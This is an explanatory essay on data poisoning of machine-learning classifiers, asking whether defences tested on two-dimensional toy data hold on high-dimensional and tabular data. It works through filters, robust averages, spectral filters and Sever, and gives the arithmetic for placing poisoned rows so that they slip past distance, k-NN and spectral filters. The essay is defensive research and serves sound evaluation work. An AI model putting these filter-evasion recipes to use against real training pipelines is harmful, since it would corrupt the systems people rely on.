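# Do data poisoning defences tested on two-dimensional toy data hold up on high-dimensional and tabular data?

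## Data poisoning, its defences and why studies begin in two dimensions

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model makes errors the attacker wants. Many systems are exposed to this because they learn from material that strangers supply, such as web pages, product reviews and insurance claims. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from labelled email. The attacker sends spam filled with words from ordinary email. These messages enter the training set correctly labelled as spam, and the retrained filter begins to score ordinary email as spam too.

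Researchers often demonstrate an attack or a defence first on toy data, a small synthetic dataset that usually has two features so that readers can see the outcome in a plot. The data that people want to protect may have thousands of columns, or columns that mix ages, incomes and postcodes. Results on toy data may not hold on such data, so they need to be tested there. Some caution is warranted even when applying results from one realistic setting to another, because *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which the success of backdoor and targeted attacks varied substantially with the training protocol, the architecture and the dataset.

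### The poisoning game

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe data poisoning as a game between an attacker and a defender. There are n clean training points, each with a list of numbers x (the features) and a label y, which is +1 or −1. The attacker studies these points and adds εn more. The defender receives the mixture without knowing which points are which, removes those that look suspicious, and trains a model on the rest. The attacker tries to maximise the model's test error, which is the share of separate, clean test points that it misclassifies, and the defender tries to minimise it.

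The budget ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean points. With 10,000 clean points and ε = 3%, the attacker adds 300 points, which make up 2.9% of the 10,300 the defender sees. The difference is trivial at this budget, but at ε = 30% the poisoned share is only 23%, so two papers that both report "30% poison" may have used different amounts.

The attacker in this game also knows the test set and the defender's whole procedure, which gives the attacker a generous advantage. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, justify this choice by arguing that security should not depend on secrecy. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, recommend this "white-box" setting for judging defences because it gives the worst case. However, the attacker may only add points, not change existing ones. Steinhardt and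 colleagues argue that this restriction is reasonable because systems take in new data all the time, while altering stored records would first require a break-in. Other studies relax the restriction. For example, Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, lets the attacker overwrite one to five rows of a table and states the budget in rows.

### What the attacker wants and what he controls

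An indiscriminate attack is meant to raise the model's overall error on ordinary test data. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls this availability poisoning, because a model that errs everywhere is unusable, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) also lists it as "untargeted". A targeted attack changes the prediction for chosen inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. A backdoor makes the model give a chosen output whenever a trigger pattern is present. The trigger might be a small patch that the attacker pasted into the corner of some training images while relabelling them. Unlike the other attacks, a backdoor requires the attacker to alter both the training data and the input at test time.

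The attacker's aim determines what a fair test must measure. In Alparslan's experiments, the attack flipped the predictions for chosen rows but hardly changed performance on the rest, so a defender who watched only average test error would have missed it.

Attackers also differ in how much of a training point they can control. The simplest attack is a label flip, which gives an existing point the wrong label. NIST notes that this may require a large percentage of poisoned samples if the goal is indiscriminate harm, though it works well against a few chosen targets. An attacker with full control of the features can put the point anywhere that counts as valid data. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) tested this kind of attack in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. They trained a classifier on 100 images to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. They then took one image with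 a flipped label and shifted its pixels step by step in whatever direction raised the error. In their example runs, this one image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, significantly more than a random flip did.

Some attacks fall in between. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) fixes the labels of the poisoned points in advance and lets the attacker optimise only their features. In clean-label attacks, someone else assigns the labels, as when an antivirus engine labels the files that an attacker submits. A label flipper can use only positions that clean points already occupy, so a defence tested only against label flips has not been tested against the stronger attacker, who can place points elsewhere.

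### Filters, robust averages and certificates

Sanitisation removes suspicious points before training. Koh and colleagues give a general description that covers most filters. The defender computes a summary of the mixed data, uses it to give each point an anomaly score, and discards the points that score above a threshold. The attacker is left with the feasible set, which contains all valid data points that would pass the filter. Koh and colleagues study five scoring rules. Below, m is the centroid (the average position) of the class whose label the point carries, and m′ is the centroid of the other class.

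| Rule | Score of a point (x, y) | Points it removes |
|---|---|---|
| L2, or sphere | length of x − m | those far from their class centroid in any direction |
| Slab | absolute value of (m − m′)·(x − m) | those far from their centroid along the line joining the two centroids |
| Loss | training loss of (x, y) under a model fitted to all the data, unfiltered | those the model fits badly |
| SVD | length of the part of x outside the main subspace | those that stick out of the few directions that hold most of the data |
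| k-NN | distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour (k = 5) | those with no close company |

A two-dimensional example shows how the L2 and slab rules differ. Biggio and colleagues drew two classes from round Gaussian clouds centred at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), with a variance of 0.6 in each direction. Suppose the defender knows these centres and wants to drop the outermost 5% of the positive class. The L2 threshold is then a distance of about 1.9, and the slab threshold is a score of about 4.6. A point labelled positive at (−1.5, 0), in the middle of the negative class, has a distance of 3 and a slab score of 9, so both rules remove it. A point labelled positive at (1.5, 4) has a distance of 4 but a slab score of 0. The L2 rule removes it, but the slab rule keeps it because it is designed to ignore every direction except the one that separates the classes.

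The threshold also removes clean points, because Koh and colleagues remove 5% of each class and allow the attacker at most ε = 3%. It can still leave poison in the data. If the classes are equal in size and the attacker puts all his points in one of them, poison makes up 5.7% of that class, so removing 5% would leave some of it in even with a perfect ranking.

A defender does not know the true centroids and has to estimate them from data that already contain the poison. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore distinguish the filter a real defender would have from an "oracle" filter, which uses the true centroids and so cannot be built in practice. The difference can be large. With ε = 30%, the attacker subverted the real filter and drove the error on a two-digit image task to 40%, whereas the error bound for the oracle filter was 7%.

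Robust averages address that weakness. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 is 22, while the median is 3 and would stay at 3 even if the last number were a million. For points with several coordinates, *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) defines the usual extensions. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each column separately. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the values at each end of every column and averages the rest. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. However, *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) points out that the error an attacker can cause in the coordinate-wise and geometric medians grows with the number of columns.

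A certificate is a proven limit on the harm that any attack can do within a stated budget and set of assumptions. The certificates of Steinhardt and colleagues are approximate because they assume that error on the training data tracks error on the test data, and that the filter does not remove clean points the model needs.

### What two dimensions are good for

The introductory figure in Koh and colleagues is a good example of the argument from toy data. Its three panels show synthetic points in two colours. In the left panel, a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with a straight line and the widest margin it can, divides the clean data well. In the middle panel, a small amount of poisoned data has rotated the line. In the right panel, the defender has drawn an ellipse around each class and discarded the points outside, which returns the line to its correct position.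 A newcomer can understand the attack and the defence in a few seconds. Koh and colleagues call this defence hypothetical, though, and their experiments use datasets with between 784 and 89,527 columns.

In two dimensions, a single plot can show the decision boundary, the poisoned points and the filter. Boundaries in high-dimensional data can rarely be inspected directly, which is why *Shapes are not enough* (2026) also uses a two-dimensional toy example to study the related problem of inputs altered to fool a trained model.

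Two-dimensional data also permit checks that are impractical in higher dimensions. Biggio and colleagues computed the error for every position of the poisoned point within a square, retraining the classifier each time, and plotted the path of their attack over a coloured map of the results. The map let them confirm that the attack reached a reasonably good peak in the error. With 100 steps per axis, such a map requires training the classifier 10,000 times, which takes little computing time when each class has 25 training points. Adding a third column would raise that to a million. Such a map is impossible for the 784 pixels of a digit, so researchers have to trust that the search found a strong attack. Costa and colleagues report that in earlier work on tables with numerical and categorical columns, only toy examples could be solved to proven global optimality, which means that the worst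 attack is sometimes known only for toy data.

### Three meanings of dimension, and what a table adds

People who say that a defence "fails in high dimensions" may have any of three quantities in mind.

The ambient dimension is the number of columns. The effective dimension is the smaller number of directions in which the data vary appreciably. A table that records height in both centimetres and inches has two height columns, but they vary along only one direction. In the SVD rule, Koh and colleagues use a working definition of effective dimension, the smallest number of directions that leaves out only about 5% of the data's total squared size. The number of model parameters is distinct from both dimensions. A linear classifier has one weight per column, so columns and parameters rise together and experiments on linear models cannot separate their effects. A neural network can have many parameters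 even when the data have few columns. With two inputs and a single hidden layer of 100 units, it has 401 parameters, and its boundary may bend around individual poisoned points, which a straight line cannot do.

Data are tabular when their columns differ in meaning, unit and type, which has little to do with how many columns there are. The tables in Alparslan's study have between 4 and 100 columns, far fewer than a small image. Every column of a digit image is a brightness between 0 and 1, and every column of a bag-of-words text is a count. A customer record holds an age in years, an income in euros and a postcode, which is written in digits but is not a quantity. Three of the five rules above (L2, SVD and k-NN) measure lengths or distances directly. Between two customer records, a gap of 50 euros therefore outweighs a gap of 40 years unless the defender rescales the columns, so the choice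 of scale is part of the defence.

Data types also limit the attacker. An attack that moves a point continuously through space may produce an impossible record, such as one with a value halfway between two postcodes or a discharge date before the admission date. There is less evidence on this than the amount of poisoning research would suggest. NIST observes that all but one of the clean-label targeted attacks it reviews had been tried only on continuous image data, and Alparslan chose tables with only numerical columns so that the handling of categories would not confound the result.

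### Two opposite mistakes

A toy result can make a defence look better than it is. The ellipse in the introductory figure works because the poison lies clearly outside it. When Koh and colleagues designed attacks to pass the filters, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a spam classifier with 5,116 columns from 3% to 24%. Someone who relied on the figure would have deployed a filter that gave little protection against an attacker who knew about it.

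The reverse mistake, which gets less attention, is to drop a defence because it failed on two-dimensional data when the low dimension caused the failure. The SVD rule on the Gaussian toy described earlier is an example. The mean squared value of the data is 2.85 in the horizontal direction and 0.6 in the vertical. Keeping only the horizontal direction would leave out 17% of the total, more than the 5% allowed, so the rule must keep both. Together they span the plane, so every point, clean or poisoned, scores exactly zero, and the filter has no basis for choosing which points to remove. The toy therefore can't test the SVD rule, although the attacks just mentioned also got past it.

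The layout of the classes can produce the same error. Steinhardt and colleagues found that their oracle filter worked on digit images, where the classes are far apart, but failed on film reviews, where the centroids are close together. A toy dataset with overlapping classes is more like the reviews in this respect, however few columns it has. If a team whose data resembles the digits rejects the filter because it fails on such a toy dataset, they are unlikely to find out that it would have worked for them.

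## Writing down the toy result and planning the comparison

### From a plot to a testable claim

Nobody can test "the defence fails on this plot" on another dataset, because the sentence leaves out too much. A testable version names the attack and what the attacker knows, the defence and its threshold, the data, the model, and the measure of harm. With invented numbers, it might read:

An attacker who knows the filter and all 100 clean rows adds three points anywhere in the square from −4 to 4 on each axis. The defender estimates each class centroid from the clean and added points together, drops the 5% of each class farthest from its centroid, and trains a linear support vector machine. Over 200 fresh draws of the data, the average test error rises from 3% to at least 10%.

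A critic can now dispute a specific part of this, and a researcher can extend it by changing one part and keeping the rest.

In the digit experiment of Steinhardt and colleagues, the error reached 40% when the filter used estimated centroids, but none of their attacks pushed it above 4% when the filter used the true ones. Whether distance filters protect digit images therefore depends on which centroids they use, a detail that most summaries would omit.

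It also helps to decide whether the plot supports the claim that a defence protects, that it breaks, or that it beats another defence. The claim that a defence protects covers every attack within the budget, so one successful attack refutes it and no number of failed attacks proves it. One successful attack is enough to show that a defence breaks, but that attack may rely on something peculiar to the toy data. A ranking of two defences can hold on new data where both protect badly, and it can reverse where both work. A team choosing between two filters needs the ranking to transfer, but a team deciding whether to accept data from strangers needs the protection to transfer, because the better filter may still be useless.

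### The support vector machine of 2012

On their Gaussian toy data, Biggio and colleagues attacked a linear support vector machine and one with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can draw curved boundaries. They measured the harm on 500 validation points per class. With the RBF kernel, the poisoned point stopped at a peak in the loss, which was also where classification error was highest in the area of interest. With the linear model, the loss kept growing as the point moved outwards. The researchers confined the point to a square from −4 to 4, and it stopped in a corner. The harm in that run therefore depended on the square they had chosen.

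The search method also worked on the handwritten digits. It turned a 7 into something closer to a 1, and the damage grew steadily as the researchers added more poisoned images. However, they tested only the linear model on digits, so the RBF result was shown only on toy data. They tested no defence in either setting. They reported high variance between runs, which they attributed to the small samples.

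The small samples may have exaggerated the effect as well. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, criticise earlier evaluations for using heavily subsampled sets of images of the digits 1 and 7. When they tested that pair with no defence, the best of several strong attacks raised the error of a linear support vector machine by only 2.4 percentage points at ε = 3%. In a 2012 experiment, one poisoned image among 100 had raised it by at least 10 points. The experiments differ in more than the number of rows, so the comparison can't establish the cause, but it is a good reason to include the row count in the claim.

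### The "points" task of 2021

Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, study indiscriminate attacks, which they call denial-of-service attacks. Their toy dataset, "points", has two features, three classes and 300 rows, split equally into training, validation and test sets. As in the 2012 work, the attacker relabels a genuine point and moves it towards higher validation loss, but the model is a small neural network. In the plotted example, the point moves from (−0.74, −1.18) to (2.96, −3.7) in 26 steps. They checked this path against what they call the "ground truth", an error map like the one from 2012.

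The defence uses the poisoned model itself. The defender trains the network on the mixed data and sorts the rows by the probability the network assigns to each row's given label. The defender then removes the rows below the point where this probability rises most steeply, retrains and repeats. This works if the clean majority determines what the network learns, so that wrong labels receive low probabilities.

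The researchers tested the defence on "points" and on six real datasets, four of images and two of tables. Four of the seven results are below. In these, about 10% of the training rows were poisoned, and all figures are averages over five runs.

| Dataset | Columns | Training rows | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | Accuracy after filtering | Poison left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| points | 2 | 100 | 94% | 92% | 94% | 34% |
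| breast cancer (table) | 30 | 100 | 96% | 89% | 92% | 34% |
| spambase (table) | 57 | 200 | 88% | 81% | 84% | 55% |
| digits 1 and 7 | 784 | 100 | 99% | 86% | 97% | 13% |

The last column requires a conversion because the false-negative rates that Müller and colleagues report must be shares of all rows, not of the poisoned rows. They give a rate of 9% for removing a random tenth of the rows, which would leave 90% of the poison in place. Their average rate of 2% for the filter therefore means that it missed about a fifth of the poison, not one poisoned row in 50. A claim has to define its measure to prevent this misreading.

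Filtering raised accuracy on all seven datasets, so the basic idea carried over from the plot, but the amount of recovery did not. The filter recovered all of the lost accuracy on the toy data, most of it on the digits, and less than half on the two tables. The toy data was also a very mild test, because the attack lowered accuracy there by only one or two percentage points, or one or two rows in a test set of 100. The optimised attack did no more damage on "points" than random label flips, although it was clearly stronger on spambase and the digits.

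The ranking of defences also changed. One rival filter, which scored rows by Euclidean distance within each class, left about 11% of the poison in the toy dataset "points", compared with 34% for the new defence, though it removed more clean rows. On spambase it left nearly all the poison in, compared with 55% for the new defence, and on the breast cancer table it left 85%, compared with 34%. Someone who chose the filter that removed the most poison from the toy data would have picked the worse one for both tables.

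Müller and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, in which an attacker who knew the defence could look for harmful points to which the poisoned model still gives a high probability. Their results also cannot show why the tables were harder, because the datasets differ in columns, rows, classes and separation all at once.

### Settings that a toy fixes unnoticed

The most important of these settings is probably the number of rows per column. The Gaussian toy of 2012 has 25 training rows per column, while the digit experiment that followed has about 0.13. With fewer rows than columns, a linear model can usually fit every training label, including the wrong ones. An attacker who knows the test set can also exploit its particular rows. Suya and colleagues saw this on Dogfish, an image dataset with 1,800 training rows and 2,048 columns. A 3% poisoning budget raised the error on the test rows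 from 0.8% to 31.8%, but on the clean training rows only to 6.5%, so most of the apparent damage was specific to the test rows. In a planned comparison, the attacker should therefore optimise against a validation set, and the researcher should measure the harm on rows the attack did not use.

Class separation is easy to overlook because the plot makes it look natural. In the Gaussian toy, the class centres are 3 apart and each cloud has a standard deviation of 0.77, so the best possible straight line misclassifies about 2.6% of points. Few real tables have classes this well separated. On Adult, a table of census records, Suya and colleagues report an error of 21.5% before any attack.

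Both toy features have the same unit and spread, so a circle is a sensible shape for a filter. Because both are continuous, every point in the plane is a valid record. The classes are the same size, and Müller and colleagues expect their defence to do worse when class sizes differ. The linear model has only two weights and an intercept, so it has little room to fit a poisoned point without moving the whole line.

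Small toy datasets also give coarse results. With 100 clean rows, a 3% budget is three poisoned rows, and the next possible budget is 4%. A rule that drops 5% of a class of 25 must remove either one row or two. The outcome can then depend on where a single clean row falls. Synthetic rows are easy to generate, so a researcher can remedy this by drawing the toy dataset several hundred times and measuring the error on 100,000 fresh rows each time.

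The grid search that finds the worst position on a toy is infeasible in 1,000 columns. Even if the attacker could choose only the lowest or the highest value in each column, there would be 2^1000 positions, a number with 302 digits. The claim that no position gets past a filter is therefore close to proven only on the toy. The grid search is also limited in two dimensions because it places one point at a time. Searching three points jointly on a grid with 100 steps per axis would mean checking about 10^12 ordered arrangements. If the toy study used a grid and the larger study uses gradients, the attack has changed along with the dimension. Running the gradient attack on the toy as well, and checking it against the grid, avoids changing both at once.

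### Changing one thing at a time

The sequence below starts from a toy with 100 clean rows and two columns.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the toy | Only the random draw | Every part of the written claim |
| Add uninformative columns | 2, 10, 100, then 1,000 columns | 100 rows |
| Add columns and rows together | The same columns, with 100, 500, 5,000, then 50,000 rows | 50 rows per column |
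| Vary the separation | The spread of each class | Two columns, the class centres, the attacker's square |
| Reduce a real table | 2, 10, then all numerical columns | The rows and the model |
| Restore the column types | Categories, whole numbers and missing values return | The rows and the model |
| Change the model | For example, from a linear model to decision trees | The data and the poisoned rows |

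An uninformative column has the same distribution in both classes, so it doesn't help predict the label. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the success of their attack on film reviews to such columns and to the large number of columns overall, because irrelevant features give the attacker more room without moving the classes apart. Running both versions of this test helps separate possible causes. If the defence fails with 100 rows but holds with 50 rows per column, it lacked data. If it fails in both, adding rows up to that ratio does not fix it. The researcher should keep the budget at the same percentage and set the filter's threshold as a percentage too. With two columns, a threshold distance of 1.9 removes the outermost 5% of a class. With 1,000 columns of the same variance, a typical clean row lies about 24 from its centroid, so the same threshold would remove every clean row.

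Separation is hard to vary on its own. Suya and colleagues tried to vary it and the attacker's range independently on the digits 1 and 7. They changed only the range by letting poisoned pixels go up to 10 instead of 1, which is impossible for a real image but leaves the clean data unchanged. The damage rose from 2.4 to 15.6 points. To reduce separation, they replaced the clearest images with copies of images near the boundary. The damage rose to 8.1 points, but the gap between the classes had also shrunk relative to the attacker's range, so separation may not explain the whole rise. A Gaussian toy avoids this problem if the researcher widens the clouds while keeping the centres and the attacker's square fixed. Raising the variance from 0.6 to 2.25 increases the best possible error from 2.6% to about 16%. A filter that still drops 5% will then allow a wider region, and the researcher should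 report that too.

The two common ways to reduce a real table are to keep a few predictive columns or to use principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Keeping columns preserves the original meaning of every value, while principal components mix columns such as age and income and may have little to do with the label. In either case, the researcher should fit the reduction on clean data so that the poison cannot influence it. The researcher should also report the clean error at each size, because two columns of a real table may predict so badly that poisoning can do little further damage.

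Restoring the column types usually requires a different attack. Steinhardt and colleagues could not use their gradient attack on text, where every entry is a whole number. They solved an integer optimisation problem instead, and for the film review data, which was too large for that, they randomly rounded a continuous solution. If a defence seems to improve once the categorical columns are restored, the new attack may be weaker. Running the new attack on the numerical version of the same table shows how much of the difference is due to the attack.

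The model comes last because changing it can overturn everything before it, and which model is more vulnerable depends on the attacker's aim. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, giving 20% of digit images random wrong labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a linear classifier, by 7 points, and that of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, by less than 1 point. That experiment used a single random seed. Alparslan found the opposite order on numerical tables with a targeted attack. Adding one wrongly labelled copy of the target row flipped 98.7% of the random forest's correct predictions, but only 1.8% of logistic regression's. For CatBoost, another method based on decision trees, the figure was 52%.

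Changing one thing at a time can miss combined effects. For example, a filter may work with many columns or with overlapping classes but fail when the data has both. When a result changes late in the sequence, it is worth undoing one earlier change and rerunning the test.

### Controls

Every step needs four further runs, since a poisoned and filtered model on its own says little about the filter.

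One run applies the defence without an attack, to measure how much harm the defence does by itself. On clean data, the filter of Müller and colleagues removed between 0.9% and 2.8% of the rows, and accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. But when Suya and colleagues combined the sphere and slab rules on the digits 1 and 7, the clean error doubled from 1.2% to 2.4%. That increase is as large as some attacks would cause with a small poisoning budget.

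Another run applies the attack without the defence. At ε = 3%, the best attacks of Suya and colleagues, with no filter, added 3.2 points of error on Adult and 31.9 on the Enron emails. If a defended model's error rose by 3 points, the defence would have prevented most of the damage on Enron but almost none on Adult. The "points" task has the same problem as Adult, because a defence can't show much when the attack adds only a point or two of error.

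A third run removes the same number of rows as the filter, but at random, and retrains the model. Any filter shrinks the training set and will discard some poison by chance, so its benefit is how much better it does than random removal. Müller and colleagues include a random baseline, but it removes as many rows as were actually poisoned instead of as many as their filter removed. On clean data it therefore removes nothing, while the filter removes up to 2.8%. They also use the baseline only to compare detection rates, so their results do not show how accurate the model would have been after random removal.

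The last run inserts the same rows with correct labels. Alparslan's experiments are a good model for this. One arm replaced randomly chosen rows of the table with wrongly labelled copies of a target row. The other replaced the same rows with correctly labelled copies, so the two tables differed only in those labels. Across all datasets, models and budgets, the correctly labelled copies flipped only one correct prediction, which indicates that the wrong labels caused the damage. In tabular foundation models, which are pretrained models that predict a row from labelled rows supplied at prediction time, a single correctly labelled copy also fixed about four in five of the predictions that had been wrong.

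This control is easy to run on toy data because the researcher knows the distributions and can label each inserted point with its more likely class. In a real table, an optimised row may describe a customer who never existed and so has no true label. Copies of clean rows, as in Alparslan's design, avoid this problem, but they are a suitable control only for attacks that copy rows. For an optimised attack, the closest substitute is to have someone who knows the data label the invented records, without telling them what the records are for.

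## Adding columns and parameters while the rest stays fixed

### One filter with two columns and with 1,000

In this example, the clean rows of a single class follow a standard Gaussian distribution, so the columns are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker adds poisoned rows at ε = 3%. The defender uses an oracle filter, which discards every row beyond a fixed radius from the true class centre and keeps 95% of clean rows.

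To move the mean as far as possible, the attacker places all his rows at one spot just inside the radius. The mean then moves by the poisoned share, 2.9%, times the radius. With two columns the radius is 2.45 and the mean moves by 0.07 standard deviations. With 1,000 columns the radius is 32.8 and the mean moves by 0.95. (The loss of 5% of the clean rows would raise both shifts by about a twentieth, which the figures here ignore.)

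The growth comes from the lengths of the clean rows. A row's squared length is the sum of d squared values, one per column, each averaging 1, so a typical row has a length of about √d. The spread around that length stays at about 0.7 however many columns there are. With many columns, the clean rows lie in a thin shell, and a radius that keeps 95% of them must be about √d + 1.2. A clean row's length comes from hundreds of small deviations in different columns, but the attacker can put the same length into a single direction, which moves the mean by roughly ε√d.

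In the simplest version of the attack, a poisoned row has the value 32.8 in one column and 0 in the other 999. Fewer than one in a million clean values fall outside the range −5 to 5, so anyone who looked at that column would notice the poison at once. The filter misses it because it checks only the row's total length. The slab rule would miss it too if the two classes had the same average in that column.

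The effect of a mean shift on test error depends on its direction. Ignoring sampling error, a classifier that assigns each row to the nearer of two centroids, 3 standard deviations apart, misclassifies 6.7% of clean rows. Moving one centroid 0.95 standard deviations straight towards the other raises this to 8.9%, while moving it the same distance sideways raises it to only 7.9%. The √d growth describes how far an attacker can shift the mean, and some high-dimensional datasets resist attack despite it.

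Robust averages have the same problem. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, report that the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median can both have errors of order ε√d, even with unlimited data. In the example, poison placed above a column's median moves it by only 0.038. If the attacker does this in all 1,000 columns, the errors combine to 0.038 × √1,000, or 1.19. A row with the value 1 in every column is enough, and it would also pass the distance filter because its length is 31.6.

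| Columns | Filter radius | Shift of the filtered mean | Shift of the coordinate-wise median | Shift of the geometric median (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.45 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 4.28 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 32.8 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 0.95 |

The coordinate-wise median is better than the filtered mean with two columns but worse with 100, even when nothing else changes. A team that picked its defence from a two-dimensional plot would therefore choose the worse of the two for a wide table.

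### When every row is far from every other

The k-NN filter relies on clean rows having close neighbours, which stops being true as independent columns accumulate.

With two columns, the distance between two randomly chosen clean rows averages 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.9. With 1,000 columns, it averages about 44.7 with a standard deviation of only 1, so most pairs of rows are nearly the same distance apart. Among 10,000 clean rows, a typical row's fifth-nearest neighbour is then about 42 away, hardly closer than a row picked at random, whereas with two columns, a row near the centre has its fifth-nearest neighbour about 0.03 away.

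This can reverse the filter's ranking. Suppose the attacker inserts a row with the value 10 in one column and 0 in all others. With two columns, the row is several units from the nearest clean row, and the filter removes it easily. With 1,000 columns, its fifth-nearest neighbour is about 31 units away, compared with 42 for a typical clean row. The filter would discard clean rows first, even though none of them has a value near 10.

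*Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2020) tested a k-NN filter on synthetic data with 50 to 200 columns. The filter's F1 score for detecting poison was below 0.1, where 1 means that it removed all the poison and nothing else. The number of columns may not fully explain this low score, because an attacker can beat a filter with k = 5 in any number of columns by putting six or more poisoned rows in the same place, so that each one's five nearest neighbours are also poisoned. A test of this filter should therefore include both scattered and clumped poison.

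### Finding the direction that the poison shares

The attack on the mean also raises the variance in the attacked direction. In the example, clean data has a variance of 1 in every direction. Poison placed at the filter's edge raises it in the attacked direction to 1.14 with two columns and to 31 with 1,000. The extra room that makes the attack so strong with 1,000 columns also makes it far easier to detect, provided the defender measures the variance in that direction.

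The attacker can't avoid this trade-off. To move the mean by a distance s with a poisoned share p, the poisoned rows must lie on average s/p from the clean mean along that direction, which adds at least about s²/p to the variance. For a shift of 0.95, this minimum is about 31.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, used this observation to build a defence now usually called a spectral filter. The defender computes the covariance matrix, which records how each column varies and how the columns vary together, then finds the direction of greatest variance (the top eigenvector) and the variance in that direction (the top eigenvalue). If that variance is about what clean data would have, he accepts the mean. If it is clearly larger, he measures how far each row lies along that direction, removes the most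 extreme rows and starts again. The proof shows that each round removes some of the poison and almost none of the clean data.

The resulting error bounds do not grow with the number of columns, as ε√d does. Diakonikolas and Kane give the smallest error any method can guarantee. It is of order ε for Gaussian data with a known covariance, ε√log(1/ε) if the defender knows only that the tails are as thin as a Gaussian's, and σ√ε if the defender knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction. At ε = 3% and σ = 1, these are about 0.03, 0.06 and 0.17, ignoring constant factors, and efficient algorithms reach these levels in many cases. The attacker in these results is stronger than the one in the poisoning game because it can also delete clean rows.

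A method that could resist the attack was known before 2016. The Tukey median, which in effect takes a median along every direction at once, achieves an error of order ε on Gaussian data, but the known ways of computing it take time that grows exponentially with the number of columns. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) adds that the shortcuts for computing such estimators work poorly in high dimensions. The spectral filter contributed a method that runs in a practical amount of time.

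The filter's assumptions matter more than its speed, though. The simple version requires the defender to know the covariance of the clean data. If the defender must estimate that too, the 2016 guarantee for Gaussian data requires on the order of d²/ε² rows. For 1,000 columns at ε = 3%, that is about 1.1 billion rows, before constants and logarithms. The filter may work with far fewer, but the guarantee does not cover that case.

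### What the spectral filter misses

Clean data also vary more in some directions than in others by chance, and the filter can act only on variance that exceeds this. With 1,000 columns and 10,000 clean rows, the largest measured variance in any direction is about 1.7, even though the true variance is 1 in every direction. With 500 rows, it is about 5.8.

A standard result in random matrix theory is that, when there are many rows and columns, an added variance below √(d/n) in one direction leaves the top eigenvalue essentially unchanged. A shift of s adds a variance of about s²/ε, so the attacker can keep the poison hidden while the shift is below √(ε√(d/n)). This approximation assumes a large sample, Gaussian clean data with a variance of exactly 1, and poison that lies in a single direction, and it uses ε in place of the slightly smaller poisoned share.

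For 1,000 columns, the formula gives a hidden shift of about 0.10 with 10,000 rows and 0.21 with 500, compared with 0.95 under the distance filter in both cases. With 10,000 rows, the spectral filter therefore limits the attacker to nearly the same shift as the distance filter did with two columns, which was 0.07. A real filter will do somewhat worse because, just above the threshold, the top eigenvector points only partly towards the poison, so the defender removes many clean rows along with the poisoned ones.

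An attacker can put the whole 0.10 shift in the direction that the model relies on most, where ordinary sampling error is only about 0.01. The total sampling error is larger than the shift, but it is spread over 1,000 directions. As Diakonikolas and Kane note, the mean of n clean rows is off by about √(d/n), which is 0.32 with 10,000 rows.

This suggests running the uninformative-column test with both a distance filter and a spectral filter. If only the distance filter fails as the number of columns grows, the toy result was specific to distance filters, and "the defence fails in high dimensions" would be too broad a conclusion.

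### From averages to trained models

A defender usually wants a good model, and estimating the mean is only a step towards one. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies the spectral idea to training itself. It first fits the model to all the data, then computes the gradient of the loss for each row. This gradient is a list with one number per parameter, showing how the row's loss responds to small changes in that parameter. Poisoned rows can distort the model only if their gradients are large and point in a common direction. Sever finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, scores each row by its squared distance from the average along that direction, removes the rows with the highest scores, and refits the model.

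The guarantee is that the final model is close to one where the average gradient on clean data is zero. The error is of order σ√ε, whatever the number of parameters, where σ² is the largest variance of the clean gradients in any direction. According to the paper, naive outlier removal tolerates only a poisoned fraction of order 1/√d. For 1,000 columns that is about 3%, the fraction at which ε√d reached roughly 1 in the example above.

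Sever's guarantees are weaker for particular models than this suggests. For support vector machines and logistic regression, the bound on excess loss is of order ε^(1/4), which is about 0.42 at ε = 3%, ignoring constants. For comparison, a logistic regression with all its weights at zero has a loss of 0.69. For least-squares regression, the guarantee assumes on the order of d⁵/ε² rows, or about 11 trillion for 100 columns at the same ε. The case for using Sever on ordinary data therefore rests mostly on experiments.

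One of those experiments used a synthetic classification task with 500 Gaussian columns. A filter that removed rows with high loss left an error above 30% when the poison was 1.5% of the clean data. Sever's error under the attack that hurt it most was at most 9.05% across the tested amounts of poison, up to 3%, compared with 5.8% on clean data. On the Enron emails, with 5,116 columns and 1% poison, Sever's error under the worst attack was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other defences and 3% without poison.

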